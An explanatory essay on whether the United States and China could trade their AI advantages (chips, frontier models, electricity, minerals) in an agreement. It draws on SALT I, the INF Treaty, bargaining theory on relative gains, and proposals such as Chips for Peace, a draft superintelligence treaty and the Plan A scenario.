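# Trading American and Chinese AI advantages against each other: chips, models, power, manufacturing, data and talent

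## The assets on each side and the idea of offsetting them

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), with different strengths. American companies design the best AI chips and build the most capable models. China generates more electricity and manufactures more hardware, and its companies follow quickly with capable models that anyone can download. Each government has reasons to want limits on what the other does with AI, which raises the question of whether they could offset these advantages in an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar with their nuclear forces in 1972, but chips and power stations may be too different to compare, let alone trade.

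### How the ingredients combine into a model

An AI model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. To train a language model, a developer feeds it text, has it predict each next fragment of a word (a token), measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. After trillions of tokens, the model can write passable prose and code. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers, and on problems with checkable solutions, where they reinforce the attempts that succeed.

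All of this is arithmetic, and it runs on AI chips, processors built for the calculations of AI models, such as Nvidia's H200 or Huawei's Ascend series. Compute means the computing capacity, mostly AI chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run models. A common rule of thumb for the first stage of training is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at best and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so 10,000 of them would take about two and a half weeks. With their servers and cooling, they would draw about 14 megawatts. The largest training runs are many times bigger.

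The arithmetic also gives a rough idea of which assets can substitute for others. A developer whose chips are half as fast needs twice as many of them or twice the time, and usually has a larger electricity bill. Better algorithms reach the same ability with fewer operations, but researchers find them mostly by running experiments, which also use compute. Data enters the calculation as the number of tokens, though its quality matters too. These assets can replace each other only up to a point, because training needs both chips and electricity, and a surplus of one can't make up for having none of the other.

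Chinese developers already make some of these substitutions. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), a podcast discussion, the China technology specialist Kyle Chan doubts that a single Huawei chip will ever perform like one of Nvidia's. He says Chinese firms respond by networking more of the weaker chips into larger clusters and designing models that need less computation.

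Developers need compute to train a model and also to run it (inference) each time it answers a user. AI agents, which call a model repeatedly to work through long tasks, sharply increase the demand for inference. A country's stock of chips therefore affects both how capable its best model is and how many copies of any model it can keep running. Chan thinks Chinese chips have better prospects in inference than in training.

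The developer also has to decide how to release the model. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached anywhere at the time. American companies mostly keep theirs closed, so customers send in questions and get answers back while the weights, the model's trained parameters, stay on the company's computers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it with enough compute. R. David Edelman, a former White House cyber diplomat on the same podcast, compares a closed model to a restaurant meal and an open one to getting the recipe. The comparison is a little generous to most open-weight models because, as Edelman also points out, their developers often keep the training data to themselves. Nobody can recall weights once they have been downloaded, and this is the fact that matters for bargaining.

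Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A follower can use it to narrow the gap by querying a leader's closed model, without access to the weights. An export control is a legal rule that forbids the transfer of a technology abroad or requires a license for it. The United States uses export controls to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips.

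### Who leads in what

The American lead in chips rests on US designers such as Nvidia, though much of the manufacturing is in Taiwan and a critical class of chipmaking machine comes only from the Netherlands. American laboratories also have the strongest frontier models. Edelman says their lead could be three months or eighteen, depending on whom one asks. He argues that the United States draws researchers from all over the world but could squander this advantage. American technology companies have so much cash that he suspects they can outspend the Chinese state on AI for now.

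China leads in electricity, with more spare grid capacity and more generation on the way. It has the world's largest manufacturing industry and, according to Chan, its deepest supply chain for robot parts. The data advantage he describes follows from this, because robots on Chinese factory floors produce recordings of physical work that developers use to train the next robots. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have also used open-weight models to reach users around the world.

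Bargaining over these leads would involve two complications that missile negotiations didn't have. First, the assets are of different kinds. Companies can sell chips and governments can block them at the border, while a power grid stays where it is, talented people may move, and a model is a file. Second, private firms own most of the American assets, so the US government would be bargaining with things it can regulate but doesn't own.

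### SALT I and essential equivalence

By the early 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union could each absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker, but their forces differed. The Soviet Union had more and larger land-based missiles. The United States had more warheads, more accurate missiles and more long-range bombers. It also had a working MIRV (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle), which lets one missile send several warheads to separate targets.

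The first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, SALT I, ended in May 1972 with two agreements. One of them, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, gave both sides the same small allowance of missile defences. The other, the Interim Agreement, was deliberately unequal. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I (Interim Agreement)* (2022), it froze each side's land-based and submarine-launched missiles for five years. The ceilings were as follows:

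| Launchers | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 710 | 950 |
| Total | 1,764 | 2,568 |

*SALT II*, a history from the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, explains the higher Soviet ceiling as compensation for the American lead in warheads, MIRVs and accuracy, none of which the agreement limited. Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger gave the same explanation in the Department of Defense annual report of March 1974. The two rivals signed a deal with visibly unequal numbers because each had something the other lacked, and that precedent makes an AI bargain thinkable.

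The US Congress was less comfortable with the numbers. It approved the agreement in *Public Law 92-448* (1972) but, at Senator Henry Jackson's urging, asked the president to make sure that a later treaty would not hold the United States to lower limits than the Soviet Union. Officials meanwhile adopted the phrase "essential equivalence" for the next round of talks, meaning that nuclear forces could differ in kind if neither side was inferior overall. Schlesinger's 1974 report accepted asymmetries as long as they did not all favour one party. The Department of Defense report for fiscal year 1981 gives the fullest version of the doctrine. American leads in some areas had to offset Soviet leads in others, other countries had to recognise the balance, and the Soviet Union could not have a monopoly of any major military capability.

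Officials never agreed on how to measure equality. The OSD Historical Office quotes Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, listing four possible meanings: first-strike capability, second-strike capability, numbers of launchers and warheads, or the assured ability to destroy the other country. Deputy Secretary of Defense William Clements wanted equal totals and equal rights to the heaviest missiles. Schlesinger cared most about throw weight, the payload a missile can carry, because heavy and accurate Soviet missiles with MIRVs might one day destroy American missiles in their silos. He and Kissinger served in the same cabinet but disagreed about the value of American MIRVs. At a breakfast in August 1974, Kissinger suggested letting the Soviets keep an edge in launchers in return for an American edge in MIRVed ones. Schlesinger replied that MIRVs were "a lot of crap", since the American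 ones were too small and inaccurate to threaten a silo.

The 1972 offset also began to weaken almost at once. The Interim Agreement had frozen the Soviet advantage in numbers but left the Soviets free to copy American technology, so they kept the larger numbers that compensated for that technology while they worked to catch up. They successfully tested their first MIRV in August 1973, and the historians judge that after this there was no chance of their accepting a freeze that locked in American superiority.

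At Vladivostok in November 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a simpler rule of equal limits. Each side could have up to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which up to 1,320 could be MIRVed, meaning equipped with multiple independently targetable warheads (Aerospace Corporation, 2021). The framework no longer openly traded more launchers for better technology, though each side could still choose its own mix of land missiles, submarines and bombers.

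### Two conditions for carrying the idea over

For offsetting to work in AI, the parties would first have to agree on how much of one asset offsets another. *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, a history on the website Atomic Archive, describes how, in nuclear arms talks, differences in forces and alliance commitments made it difficult to equate particular weapons or define overall strategic equivalence. But every weapon under negotiation was a means of delivering a nuclear warhead, and negotiators could fall back on counting launchers. AI has no such common unit. Compute comes closest, but it leaves out robots, factories and researchers, and it doesn't measure the value of an open-weight release.

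The two countries may not want the same thing from AI. On the Brookings podcast, Chan describes American laboratories as focused on artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any cognitive task a person can, while China's government mainly wants to spread AI through industry, medicine and public services. If he is right, a thousand advanced chips are worth different amounts to Washington and Beijing. That difference creates an opportunity to trade, but it also makes it harder to certify that the two sides are equal.

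Each party would also have to be able to verify the other's compliance. In 1972 both governments relied on satellites, which can be used to count silos and submarines, and this shaped what they agreed to limit. American briefing notes from May 1972, held by the National Security Archive, explain why the talks produced no limit on MIRVs. The United States proposed limits on testing and deployment, which it thought it could verify. The Soviets preferred limits on production and deployment but refused the on-site inspection needed to check production. The notes are an American account and naturally blame Moscow, but the technical problem was real because satellite images of a silo don't show how many warheads are on the missile inside.

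AI has a similar problem. Satellite images can show a large data centre and the power plant next to it, but not what the chips inside are computing or whether an algorithm has improved. The weights of a frontier model fit on a few portable drives.

### Tradable, or too unlike

The argument that the assets can be traded starts from what each side lacks. Chinese laboratories are short of advanced chips, while Edelman describes American data centres waiting in long queues for a grid connection. Because a model needs all its ingredients at once, each side would gain more from a little of what it lacks than from more of what it already has, and exchange usually benefits both sides in this situation. The rivals also depend on each other already. Chan points out that many American developers like to build on Chinese open-weight models, and that Chinese developers are fond of Claude, a model made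 by the American company Anthropic. The precedent of 1972 suggests that governments can sign a deal without an exact formula for equivalence if each can defend the package at home. By 2026 Washington and Beijing were already bargaining over technology at their summits.

Opponents of the exchange accept that China is short of chips. They argue that if this shortage is holding Chinese AI back, chips are the last thing a worried American government should sell, because relieving it would endanger the United States. Even Chan, who does not favor the language of an AI race, wants America to keep a lead in narrow areas such as cyber capabilities.

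It is also unclear what China would offer. It can't transfer its power grid to the United States. It could promise to limit the grid, but almost all of the electricity goes to homes and factories that have nothing to do with AI, and no government would cap it for a treaty about models. Missiles, by contrast, had one purpose, so giving some up had little effect on a country outside its nuclear strategy. China could more plausibly offer hardware, or restraint in releasing open-weight models. But it could withhold the hardware again the next year, and a promise about future releases wouldn't affect the models that people have already downloaded.

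Accounting for time makes the comparison with 1972 worse. Chan thinks American export controls slow Chinese laboratories now but also push China to build a complete chip industry. An American negotiator who counted today's chip lead at full value would repeat the mistake of the Interim Agreement from the other side of the table, by asking for concessions in return for an advantage that China expects to erode anyway. China would want to concede less, and how much less depends on how long the lead lasts, which the two governments have good reason to disagree about.

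## Bargaining theory on trading unlike assets

The United States and China can trade chips for minerals without agreeing on how many chips equal a tonne of minerals, as long as each values what it gets above what it gives up. Buying bread works the same way: the shopper would rather have the loaf, and the baker would rather have the cash. China could plausibly offer minerals in such a deal because it refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and many electronic parts. But the two countries are rivals, so the American government may mind a great deal how much China gains, whereas a shopper doesn't mind if the baker does well.

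### Bargaining with an enemy

The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin argued in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) that enemies could usefully bargain over their weapons, because their military relationship was "not one of pure conflict and opposition" (quoted on the blog Arms Control Wonk, 2019). Both superpowers wanted to make war less likely, to limit the damage if it came, and to spend less on preparing for it. An American president could even want Soviet missiles to be safe from attack, since a Soviet leader who feared losing them might fire them early.

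This reasoning, which rests on interests the two sides share, shows that rivalry doesn't rule out a deal, but it doesn't explain why one side would trade its chips for the other's minerals. That explanation comes from economics. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that most well-known attempts to link issues looked like power plays, in which a country used its strength on one issue to get its way on another. They added a second motive, mutual interest, taken from the economic theory of exchange. Two proposals that each favour one side may both fail when negotiators consider them separately, but pass as a package.

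Both motives played some part in Richard Nixon's dealings with Japan around 1970. He tied the return of Okinawa, which the United States still administered, to Japanese limits on textile exports. Japan wanted the island and Nixon wanted relief for American mills. Neither government had to calculate how much cloth Okinawa was worth. However, Japan was an ally under heavy pressure, not a rival dealing on equal terms.

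Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, treated the list of issues as something negotiators choose. Adding an issue can create or enlarge a zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that both sides prefer to no deal. It can also give the stronger party a one-sided gain or eliminate an existing zone. Sebenius notes that the value of a package need not be measured in money. Analysts can ask a delegation how much of one goal it would give up for another and use the answers to score packages, as they did for the talks on the Panama Canal and on American bases in the Philippines. The other party doesn't need to agree with these scores, because they describe only one party's preferences.

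Negotiators can change the parties as well as the issues. In one of Sebenius's examples, a buyer is too risk-averse to pay a business owner's asking price, but the sale becomes possible when the buyer brings in partners to share the risk. A Chinese minerals guarantee might work similarly. If Japan and Europe shared the supply with the United States, each would lose less if China broke its word. But each addition also makes a deal harder to negotiate. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, point out that both earlier works stressed the transaction costs of linkage. More issues bring in more ministries and create more ways for a dispute over one item to sink the rest.

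### A worked example

Suppose the United States eases its chip controls and China guarantees a supply of minerals. The figures below are invented, and each is the value a government itself puts on the change.

| Concession | Cost to the country that makes it | Value to the country that receives it |
|---|---|---|
| The US eases chip controls | 4 | 7 |
| China guarantees minerals | 3 | 6 |

Neither country would make its concession for nothing, but both gain from a trade. The United States gives up something it values at 4 for something it values at 6, a gain of 2. China gives up something it values at 3 for something it values at 7, a gain of 4. The total gain of 6 exists only because each country values the other's good more than the owner does.

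Now suppose that each government also dislikes the other's success, and subtracts k times the rival's gain from its own. The American result becomes 2 − 4k, which is negative once k exceeds 0.5, so the United States then refuses a deal that would have made it better off. China's result is 4 − 2k, so it would still accept. China can save the deal with a side payment that evens out the gains. If it pays 1, each side gains 3 and has a result of 3 − 3k, so both accept for any k below 1. In general, both sides accept as long as k is smaller than the lesser gain divided by the greater one, so an even split allows the highest k. At k = 1 each government cares only about the difference between the two gains, and no deal can give both a positive result.

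So a bargain between rivals depends on roughly equal gains, not equal assets. But comparing gains requires a common unit, even though the trade itself doesn't. If Chinese officials scored everything on a scale ten times as large, their figures would be 70 and 30. Both sides would still want the trade, but the gains would now be 2 for the Americans and 40 for the Chinese, and nobody could say who had done better without converting one scale into the other. A government that worries about its rival's gain has to estimate that gain in its own terms, for instance by its effect on military power. The two governments needn't make the same estimate. It's enough if each believes it did about as well as the other, even if neither can prove it.

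### How much do states mind a rival's gain?

International relations scholars argued for years over whether k is large. Joseph Grieco, in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), defended the realist view that no authority stands above states to protect them, so each must watch the strength of the others. On this view, states care about relative gains, meaning what they gain from a deal compared with what their rivals gain. A state will turn down a deal with large benefits for itself if it expects its partner to benefit more. His opponents, the liberal institutionalists, agreed that no such authority exists but thought that states mostly care about their own gains and that international institutions help them cooperate.

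Grieco put his claim into a formula that differs slightly from the one above. With V for a state's own payoff, W for its partner's, and g for its sensitivity to the gap between them, the value of a deal is:

U = V − g × (W − V)

In the chips-for-minerals example, the American result is 2 − 2g, so the United States refuses once g exceeds 1. This threshold corresponds to k = 0.5, since k equals g / (1 + g). However large g becomes, k stays below 1, so under Grieco's formula even an extremely suspicious state would accept a deal with equal gains.

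Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, found that Grieco's formula doesn't match the rule Grieco stated in words. Under the rule, a state that expects 25 from a deal while its partner gets 60 should refuse, because the partner gains more. But if the state's sensitivity to the gap in gains is 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, and the state accepts. Lieshout also complains that Grieco ignores what happens if there is no deal. A state threatened with destruction will join an ally that gains far more from the alliance, because the alternative is worse. This point seems to fit the chip case well, since an American negotiator should compare the chips China would have under a deal with those it would have in a few years anyway, rather than with those it has today.

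*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) uses a simple game to show how a state's concern about relative gains can follow from the constraints it faces, so that nobody has to assume it as a preference. The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) argues that scholars who merely assume different preferences will keep talking past each other, whereas they can study how a state's concern changes with its security. If Powell is right, k should vary by good and over time, even for the same country. It should be low for soybeans, which have little military use, and high for chips, which can train models for cyberattacks. It should also rise when war looks more likely, so the same trade could be acceptable one year and not the next.

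The blog post also makes a more radical claim, that all gains in bargaining are relative, because two states dividing a dollar can't both get more of it. That is true of a fixed sum, but in the chips-for-minerals example the gain of 6 doesn't exist until the two sides trade, so trading can leave both better off. Once the gain exists, dividing it is the same problem as dividing the dollar, and each side has reason to fight over its share.

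Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, showed that the worry about relative gains does the most damage when there are only two actors, and much less when there are more. It also matters less if the situation isn't a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. A prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual honesty to mutual cheating. Unfortunately the example fits both of the difficult conditions. No third country comes close to the United States or China in AI, and each of them could take the other's concession and withhold its own:

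| Gains (US, China) | China delivers | China withholds |
|---|---|---|
| US delivers | 2, 4 | −4, 7 |
| US withholds | 6, −3 | 0, 0 |

Repeating the exchange makes the deal easier to keep. If the same exchange comes up every year and one betrayal ends it for good, the United States weighs 6 now from betrayal against 2 every year from delivering. Let d be the weight a government gives next year compared with this one, including the chance that the deal will still be on offer. Delivering every year is worth 2 / (1 − d) to the United States, which exceeds 6 when d is above two thirds. For China, the threshold is only three sevenths. If China also makes its payment of 1 each year, the threshold becomes four sevenths for both, so evening out the gains makes the deal easier to keep as well as to sign.

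These calculations assume that the game stays the same from year to year. But a rival that has used the chips to pull ahead may no longer need the minerals customer, which is the commitment problem under shifting power. The two sides may also deliver at different times, and *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations* notes that the party that moves first risks exploitation. Trading in small, alternating instalments limits what either side can lose in one round. But if the deal is expected to last, each side has more reason to hold out for better terms at the start.

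### When a good trade still fails

*Rationalist Theories of War*, a set of lecture notes from the University of California, San Diego, discusses why political communities can fail to settle a conflict even though they generally want peace. The same puzzle applies to trades. The two governments in the example might never make the trade, even though it would produce a gain of 6.

One obstacle to a deal is that some assets cannot be divided. States rarely pay each other in cash for security concessions, so China would probably have to make its side payment in goods, or the United States would have to give a little less. Suppose the costs and benefits of easing chip controls rise in proportion to the number of chips. If the United States licenses nine elevenths of the chips, or about 82%, each side gains about 2.7. The split is then even, and the total falls only slightly, from 6 to about 5.5.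 The two sides can't make this adjustment if the choice is all or nothing. Officials can easily divide chip exports by licensing them by type and number. An open-weight release is harder to divide, because half a model's weights wouldn't give users a working model. Negotiators could still divide such an asset in other ways, for example by delaying a release for six months.

A worse problem is that nobody knows the true figures. If the United States really loses 7 by easing the controls, instead of 4, it ends up with a net loss of 1 and finds out too late. American officials also disagree among themselves: a sale that earns money for Nvidia may look like a pure loss to the Pentagon. And each side has a reason to lie. China could claim that the chips are worth only 4 to it, so that its gain appears to be 1, and ask the United States for a side payment of 0.5 to equalize the gains. The real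 gains would then be 1.5 for the United States and 4.5 for China, a deal that the United States would refuse at any k above one third if it knew the truth. Chinese officials who call American chips unnecessary may mean it or may be bargaining, and nobody can tell which from their words alone.

Domestic critics can together defeat a package that benefits both countries. An American senator who counts only chips sees a loss of 4, and a Chinese official who counts only minerals sees a loss of 3. Each is right about the asset they count. Senator Jackson raised this kind of objection when he demanded equal numbers after SALT I. Leaders can answer it by adding a gain on the measure the critics use, though this makes the deal more complicated. They can also use the objection as leverage, because a negotiator who says that Congress would never accept an offer may get a better one.

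### What unequal arms deals add

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the best-known case of one superpower giving up far more weapons than the other. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. That came to 1,846 Soviet missiles and 846 American ones, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* lists 979 of the Soviet missiles and 430 of the American ones as in storage or otherwise not deployed.

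Geography helps explain why Moscow accepted such a ratio. The main Soviet missile, the SS-20, could strike Western Europe but not the continental United States. According to the weapons list in the Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit*, the American Pershing 2 had a range of 1,100 miles and stood in southern West Germany. It could therefore reach the western Soviet Union within minutes. The United States had deployed only 108 Pershings, alongside 256 ground-launched cruise missiles. A Soviet planner could reasonably give up several SS-20s to get rid of one Pershing, and this is the difference in valuations that exchange theory requires for a trade.

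The United States had also built part of what it traded. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes the treaty as partly a response to the SS-20s, which had led NATO to adopt a "dual-track" policy of negotiating over missiles while deploying its own. The talks faltered repeatedly during the deployments of the early 1980s. A side with little to trade can thus acquire something to offer, though the years before the treaty were tense and an agreement was far from certain.

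The INF Treaty is weaker evidence that AI advantages can be offset against each other than the ratio of its cuts suggests. The two sides made unequal cuts, but both ended with zero missiles of the kind the treaty covered, so an American critic who counted only missiles had nothing to complain about. SALT I came closer to balancing one kind of advantage against another because it left the Soviet Union with a lasting edge in launchers, and it held up less well in American politics.

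Arms control is asymmetric when the parties accept different limits or trade one kind of weapon for another. In *Asymmetric arms control and strategic stability* (2019), Heather Williams considers scenarios for limiting hypersonic glide vehicles, which separate from a rocket and then glide and manoeuvre towards their target at more than five times the speed of sound. Gliders are a natural candidate for an asymmetric trade because Russia and China developed them partly to get past American missile defences. The two countries could in principle accept limits on gliders in return for limits on interceptors. However, the scenarios don't show that governments would agree to such a trade.

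Others doubt that anyone knows what limits on hypersonic weapons would be worth. *Technology Acquisition and Arms Control* (2022) argues that advocates of limits had not worked out which problems the weapons pose for stability between nuclear powers. They tended to assume either that the spread of the technology is dangerous in itself or that any agreement would help. The objection applies fairly well to AI, because a negotiator who doesn't know what China would do with another 100,000 chips can't judge what to ask for in return.

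These arms deals would be poor evidence for trading chips against minerals or power even if they were better evidence for trading different kinds of weapons against each other. Chips, minerals and power have no common purpose comparable to delivering or stopping a warhead.

The assets also change each other's value. A shipment of chips makes China's spare electricity more useful because the electricity can now run them, whereas destroying a Pershing missile did not make an SS-20 more useful. The chips may be worth 7 to a country with surplus power and 4 to one without, so a negotiator who values chips and power separately will misjudge both.

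Destroyed missiles can't be used again, and under the INF Treaty both sides could watch the destruction. Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* shows an American navy captain and a Soviet colonel signing the inspection report together in May 1991, after the Soviet Union eliminated the last of its 654 SS-20s. A minerals guarantee, by contrast, is a promise to keep shipping, and China can stop next year while the United States can't get back the chips it has already sold. Inspecting AI facilities would also reveal information that the inspected side may want to keep secret.

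Above all, the INF missiles were threats, and each side removed its own to get the other's removed. When the United States licenses chips to China in return for minerals, neither side removes anything. American factories get magnets, but the Chinese AI that worried Washington in the first place gets stronger.

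## Limiting oneself or opening access to a rival

Talk of "trading chips" conflates two kinds of concession. In a self-limitation, a government restricts its own AI by capping the size of training runs, pausing them, or stopping its companies from releasing a model. In an access concession, it gives its rival access to a good it had been withholding, as when the United States licenses chip exports or China allows mineral exports. The INF Treaty was an exchange of self-limitations, while a swap of chips for minerals is an exchange of access.

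### How the two concessions differ

Suppose the United States has 10 units of compute and China has 2 (invented figures). If both agree to leave a fifth idle, 8 and 1.6 remain in use, and AI develops more slowly in both countries. If the United States instead sells China 1 unit, nothing slows down. If Nvidia makes an extra unit for the sale, the world total rises from 12 to 13. If the unit comes out of American supply, the total stays at 12 and the American lead shrinks from 5:1 to 3:1. Minerals that China sells to the United States have a similar effect, because American companies can use them to build data centres faster.

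Such a trade may be good for both economies. But an agreement meant to slow AI could defeat its own purpose if one side gave the other chips, which speed AI up, in exchange for restraint. The extra chips would also leave less time to react to cheating. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leader that pauses while a follower six months behind carries on. The follower catches up in 12 months in the main example, but in only 4.4 if it has as much compute as the leader. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, claims that they already stay close to the frontier because the United States lets them evade export controls and distil American models. Wider access to chips also makes them harder to track. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that export controls simplify monitoring by concentrating compute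 in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part.

A government can lift a limit it has placed on itself whenever it likes, though it can't recover the lost time. A chip sold to China sits in a Chinese data centre, under Chinese law, and runs whatever its owner loads onto it unless it has built-in remote control. After the sale, Washington controls only the licenses for later shipments.

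The threat to stop licensing therefore gets weaker as the buyer's stock grows. If the United States stops before the first shipment of 100,000 chips, China gets none. If it stops after three shipments, China still has 300,000 chips, which keep working until they wear out or newer chips make them too expensive to run. American buyers of Chinese minerals can likewise protect themselves by stockpiling. Washington would keep more leverage if Chinese companies rented chips in data centres outside China, because the operator could cut them off.

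Limiting oneself is harder to justify at home than opening access to a rival, because it hurts the companies that were about to train the next model, whereas opening access earns money for the company that sells. Chip sales hurt people who have less to gain from them, such as defence officials and American developers who compete for the same chips. In December 2025, President Trump announced that chipmakers could sell high-end chips to China if the US government got 25% of the revenue, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), a policy brief that opposes the sales. Beijing would reportedly limit the purchases. An American concession on chips also has a drawback for China, because Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei lose customers to Nvidia.

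If the United States caps its own AI development, China can easily match it on paper by adopting the same cap. But a common cap stops the leader first and lets the follower keep advancing until it reaches the same level. If the United States instead gives China access to AI chips, China can't reciprocate in kind, because the United States isn't short of Chinese AI chips, but it can lift one of its own restrictions. In Futurism's *Heaven and Earth*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick describes such an exchange, in which China would deliver rare earths and the United States would "take down our countermeasures". Swaps like this also give each government a reason to impose restrictions that it can later trade away.

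Access concessions have an advantage over limits on oneself when someone breaks the deal. A buyer notices within weeks that minerals have stopped arriving, and can respond by holding back some or all of the chips it owes. A secret training run is much harder to notice, and the obvious response, resuming one's own training, restarts the race that the agreement was supposed to prevent. This advantage largely disappears once access comes with conditions on use, because a promise to keep chips out of weapons research is about as hard to check as a promise not to train a model.

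### Access as payment for safety commitments

An agreement can also combine the two concessions by offering access as a reward for accepting limits. Cullen O'Keefe proposed an early version in his essay *Chips for Peace* (2024). The name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 programme to share civilian nuclear technology. Under O'Keefe's proposal, the United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier AI and share the benefits of safe systems with countries that join and accept safety rules. They would also work together, for example through export controls on chips, to stop outsiders from undercutting the arrangement.

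One objection comes from the history of Atoms for Peace. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. Chips are at least as easy to divert, since the same ones can train a medical model or a model for cyberattacks. O'Keefe's defenders can reply that a coalition could share what the chips produce instead of the chips themselves. For instance, it could let other countries use a model that stays on American computers, and cut off any country that breaks the rules.

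That reply works better for countries with no AI industry than for China. Benefit sharing means giving others access to AI or a share of its proceeds, and its value to them depends on what they could make themselves. China already has capable models, so it would have little reason to accept strict limits in return for a service that its rival could switch off.

Scher and Thiergart mostly leave benefit sharing aside, but they consider a one-directional scenario in which monitoring falls mostly on the United States and China may receive older models or economic benefits. The United States would have to give access to its data centres, while China would mainly have to show restraint. An American senator would probably ask why the country that is ahead should both accept inspection and compensate its rival.

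There is a decent case for concentrating inspections in the United States. If most frontier development happens in American data centres, most of what needs inspecting is there too, and the inspections would reassure a Chinese government that might otherwise race or turn to sabotage. Compensating China is harder to defend. Washington could offer an older model that American developers have moved past, but if China is less than a year behind, Chinese developers have probably already matched any model old enough to hand over safely. Washington could offer money instead, but China could spend it on chips.

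The United States may also have an alternative to trading for Chinese restraint. Scher and Thiergart point out that if strong export controls and very good security for model weights preserved the American lead, Washington could control frontier development through domestic law, at least for a while. A trade makes more sense if that lead is less secure.

### A treaty against superintelligence

The most restrictive of these proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The halt could last for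 decades, though people could keep using current models.

The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. These limits are low. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about six times the maximum, and training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times.

Under the treaty, nobody could keep computing power equivalent to more than 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, 16 of them take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the upper one. A cheater could link many small clusters, so the scheme also depends on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and inspectors to find hidden chips. The treaty would also restrict some AI research, since better algorithms could make a limit on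 operations less effective.

Both governments formally make the same concession, but the United States gives up more in practice. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead". They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, which roughly indicates how much the United States would give up. China gives up its chance to overtake and opens its own facilities to inspection. Neither side gives the other chips or money in exchange. The treaty's benefits, such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, would help attract other countries, and sanctions could pressure those that refuse.

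An American official could object that the United States would be giving up its lead in exchange for a promise. Scher and colleagues reply that the lead isn't worth keeping if the race ends in human extinction. They report that many experts put the chance of that outcome at around 10%, and consider even that unacceptable.

Whether this reply succeeds depends heavily on how much risk the official thinks the treaty would remove. Suppose the official values preventing extinction at 1,000 and keeping the lead at 20. If the official thinks the treaty would reduce the chance of extinction by 10 percentage points, it's worth 100, which easily justifies losing the lead. If the estimate is only 1 point, the treaty is worth 10 and the United States should refuse. The two governments would also have to reach similar conclusions at about the same time. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political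 will for their treaty doesn't exist yet.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, another nonprofit, wants a slowdown with a planned end. Its proposal, Plan A, is a fictional history in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, presents the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In Gan's summary, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches the top human experts, and restart in 2040.

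Under the agreement, the two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and put them all in data centres that each side can audit. The group estimates that this would find 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post by a contributor to the scenario. A country that secretly kept the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to build an AI that gave it a decisive advantage. During the early 2030s, both countries raise a shared ceiling on capabilities at the same rate. The group doesn't want to wait much longer, partly because agreements collapse, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years.

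Plan A also includes a less obvious American concession on access. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) in a podcast interview that AI companies should publish essentially everything about how they train their models. He expects this to help other companies and countries catch up, which he considers a benefit because it prevents a monopoly. American companies would be giving their trade secrets to Chinese competitors. Chinese companies would publish theirs too, but companies that are behind usually have less to teach.

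China would have to open its data centres to American auditors and give up the option of a secret programme. The scenario also bans further advanced open-weight models, which would take away one of China's main ways of winning users abroad. However, one of the authors wrote in reply to a critic that the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban. Other countries would get data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules. Astral Codex Ten calls this a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, since no other country can do much with AI on its own.

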